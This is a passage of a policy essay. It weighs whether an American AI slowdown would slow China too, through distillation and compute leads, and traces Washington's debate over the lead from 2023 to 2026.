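Toner, Xiao and Ding's second premise, that Chinese progress follows American research, has become the most important one, because a short lead is much safer if a slowdown in America also slows China. They did not quantify this dependence in 2023. Researchers published several estimates in 2026, mostly based on how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that many companies legitimately distil their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

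The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimated that this advantage alone should produce an American lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk.

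Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of compute equals about three and a quarter months. Distillation's 6.5 months equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours described it as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months match the lag most people measured in 2026, which gives the estimate some support. But the institute had little direct evidence about distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

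Other estimates of what a compute lead is worth differ widely. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Estimate from | American compute lead | Worth in months | Months per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 times | 12 to 24 | 3.6 to 7.2 |
| Institute for Progress | 16 times | 13 | 3.25 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | 3 to 6 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

The lowest figures come from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which attributed the small lead partly to both countries dividing their chips among many companies and among uses other than AI. Its figure is for the lead expected in practice, so it may already allow for copying, while the institute's 13-month figure does not. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 21 months. Any of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of two.

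The figures for distillation point in the same direction but may not be independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimated that without distillation the gap could almost double, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argued that the lead might be "far larger than seven months". It cited the fact that Chinese models had trailed by a steady few months since early 2025, a pattern it said fitted regular copying better than independent invention. But the gap could also stay steady if Chinese laboratories read American papers, bought the same data later, or improved at the same speed.

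None of these estimates gives a value for d. The institute's estimate that distillation recovers half of the lead that compute should produce does not imply that half of any American slowdown would reach China. It measures how far copying has lifted Chinese laboratories, while d describes how their speed would change if the models they copy improved more slowly. In December 2026 tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) made a similar point on the forum LessWrong, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They asked what the gap would be if the United States slowed down, and divided Chinese ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from America, through means ranging from smuggled chips to espionage.

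### The cyclist returns

ChinaTalk's December 2026 essay on a slower America reused Toner, Xiao and Ding's 2023 image of a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. It preferred the cycling term "drafting" to "distillation", because Chinese laboratories also follow in other ways. American laboratories pay a premium for the newest training data and for reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks that models practise on, and suppliers often sell the same products more widely and cheaply months later. Followers can also use methods that others have tested, steal secrets, or hear about ideas at parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk therefore guessed that following is worth a little more than 6.5 months.

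It also guessed that the true American lead is about nine months, two more than the measured seven, because American companies have unreleased models and Chinese developers rush theirs out. In the model above, a nine-month lead would shrink to three months if China did not slow at all, or to six if China slowed half as much as the United States.

The essay examined two ways of slowing down. In the first, the government would limit companies' use of resources such as computing power or AI systems that do AI research. This would shrink the lead, but by less than one might expect, because each step in ability takes several times more compute than the last. On the Institute for Progress's scale, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead. The essay concluded that the United States would probably stay ahead.

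In the second, laboratories would keep developing models but test them for longer before release. If the extra testing took six months, Chinese laboratories would be copying material six months older, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Yet measurements based on release dates would show a seven-month lag shrinking to about one, which could produce headlines about a vanishing lead.

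### Objections

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) rejected the claim that most Chinese progress depends on American models. Beren thought that training on a stronger model's output gives a lab a good start, especially in reasoning, but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* was less dismissive, saying that such training can help a lab catch up much faster. But it judged the likely effect of three Chinese companies' use of Anthropic's models to be "very mixed", and outsiders cannot see the companies' other use of American models.

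If Beren is right, d is small, and a slowdown in America would close the gap faster than ChinaTalk expects. Some direct evidence suggests that distillation greatly improves narrow skills. One small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times. But *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes Chinese firms using distillation to make smaller, cheaper models that keep only selected skills.

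Epoch AI explained why copying might still matter in a race. It said a laboratory with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods than its richer rivals, replicating their inventions, or training on their models' outputs. Only the first lets it overtake them, but the other two bring it close enough that one invention of its own might put it ahead.

Some Chinese executives also worry that imitation keeps China behind. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best narrow the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. The Information reported a different motive, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be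 a follower" unless it became more original. These remarks are better evidence for Toner, Xiao and Ding's slipstream argument than American estimates are, because neither man gains by admitting dependence on foreign work.

American defences against distillation complicate the argument further. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious use. Anthropic reported early signs that this had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and ChinaTalk gave reasons to doubt that the effect will last. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell the conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question,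 an answer and a short summary. When a developer uses Claude for programming, Claude's actions remain visible, and a Chinese laboratory can check the resulting code by running it.

If the defences work, they will lengthen the American lead but weaken the link between American and Chinese progress that makes a slowdown safe. Chinese laboratories that no longer learn from American models will not slow down when those models improve more slowly. In the model, the lead would grow towards 13 months while d fell towards zero, and two years at three-quarters speed would then leave a lead of seven months. If the lead started at seven months and d were one half, the same slowdown would leave four. Stopping distillation would therefore help the United States in this illustration, though Chinese laboratories might respond by doing more original research.

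New chip restrictions could also lengthen America's lead. The Institute for Progress estimated that rented foreign computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, from December 2026. On the institute's scale, losing both would set China back by a little under three months on average. Some companies would be hurt much more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and income from other businesses, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have less of both.

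Nobody has good evidence about how hard it would be to regain a lost lead, which may be the strongest reason for caution. The 2023 newsletter proposed acting quickly if China came close, but that would work only if Washington noticed in time. Estimates of the gap differ by several months even when they use the same models. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A government that waited for clear evidence might act only after the lead was lost.

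Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the United States would still have most of the world's advanced chips, so it could speed up again. This reply is good if progress depends mainly on compute, but weaker if AI systems come to do much of the work of improving themselves, since whoever is ahead then might widen its lead. The same possibility makes a reckless race more dangerous, so it does not settle the matter.

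### Washington, 2023 to 2026

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader in 2023, summed up the position most senators seemed to take. In remarks quoted by Navigating AI Risks, he said he did not want China to get ahead but also insisted on safety. In his Senate testimony, Ding made the claim he shared with Toner and Xiao that the two aims were compatible. Even critics like Hannas and Chang accepted that there was probably room to slow down for a while.

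No licensing law followed. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a framework that would require developers of high-risk AI to hold a licence and have an independent body oversee them. The framework was still a draft when Blumenthal chaired another hearing on 17 September 2024, according to Hendrix's transcript. He worried that Congress would repeat its mistake with social media and do "too little too late".

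Toner, the first witness, called for transparency requirements, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability. She said these steps would "in no way impede" innovation. Her case for regulation in her opening statement was that nobody knew how long it would take to build AI smarter than people, or how hard it would be to control. She described competition with China as part of her work but did not cite China's weakness as a reason to regulate. This version of her argument depends only on the claim that good rules would do little to slow innovation, so the release of DeepSeek's R1 four months later did not weaken it.

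R1 damaged the version of the argument that relied on a long lead, but the political turn had begun slightly earlier. On the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Investors panicked over R1 the following week. The White House later called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts".

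Sacks's policies fit that claim badly. According to 80,000 Hours, he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, and The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks replied that ethics officials had approved his position. If every month counts, selling chips to a competitor should matter at least as much as asking an American company to publish its safety tests.

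In 2023, Chinese dependence on American models had been a reason to feel safe enough to regulate, but in 2026 people in Washington began to use it as a reason to close off access. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April about Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions, which the company judged to be attempts at distillation. Anthropic described two possible futures for 2028 that differed mainly in whether America had defended its compute advantage and disrupted distillation. The Institute for Progress recommended extending the lead to gain "more time and leverage" for managing the risks of automated AI research. This recommendation keeps the 2023 idea that a lead gives time for safety, but treats the lead as something the government must protect first.

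The administration gave mixed signals about whether it thought America could risk slowing down. Trump claimed in June that "we're beating China by a lot", although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the lead as eroding. That same month, his administration cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that Mythos had caused "a sea change" and that Washington had abandoned its hands-off policy months earlier. In July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on a coding leaderboard, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. So the administration tightened control because of the dangers of a particular American model, even though the lead was short, but repeated its old warning against regulation after a strong Chinese model appeared.

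In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for American companies to slow progress at the frontier, a policy now known as "pacing". Altman and Musk supported him. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relied on Reuters for the American remarks, reported the responses in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but also wanted to stay ahead. Amodei admitted that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. He had combined his proposal with calls for stricter chip controls and action against distillation, which would lengthen America's lead.

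Beijing also rejected the idea. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, argued that China takes AI risks seriously and plans much more regulation, but rejects the suggestion that its own progress is the danger. She thought a major security incident could make Beijing restrict the free release of Chinese models. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, called the belief that China would win if America slowed "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about the two countries.

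In December ChinaTalk came to nearly the same conclusion as Toner, Xiao and Ding had in 2023, that the United States could regulate on its own "without necessarily needing an agreement with China". By then the lead was about seven months, so ChinaTalk's argument had to rely on China's shortage of chips and dependence on American work.
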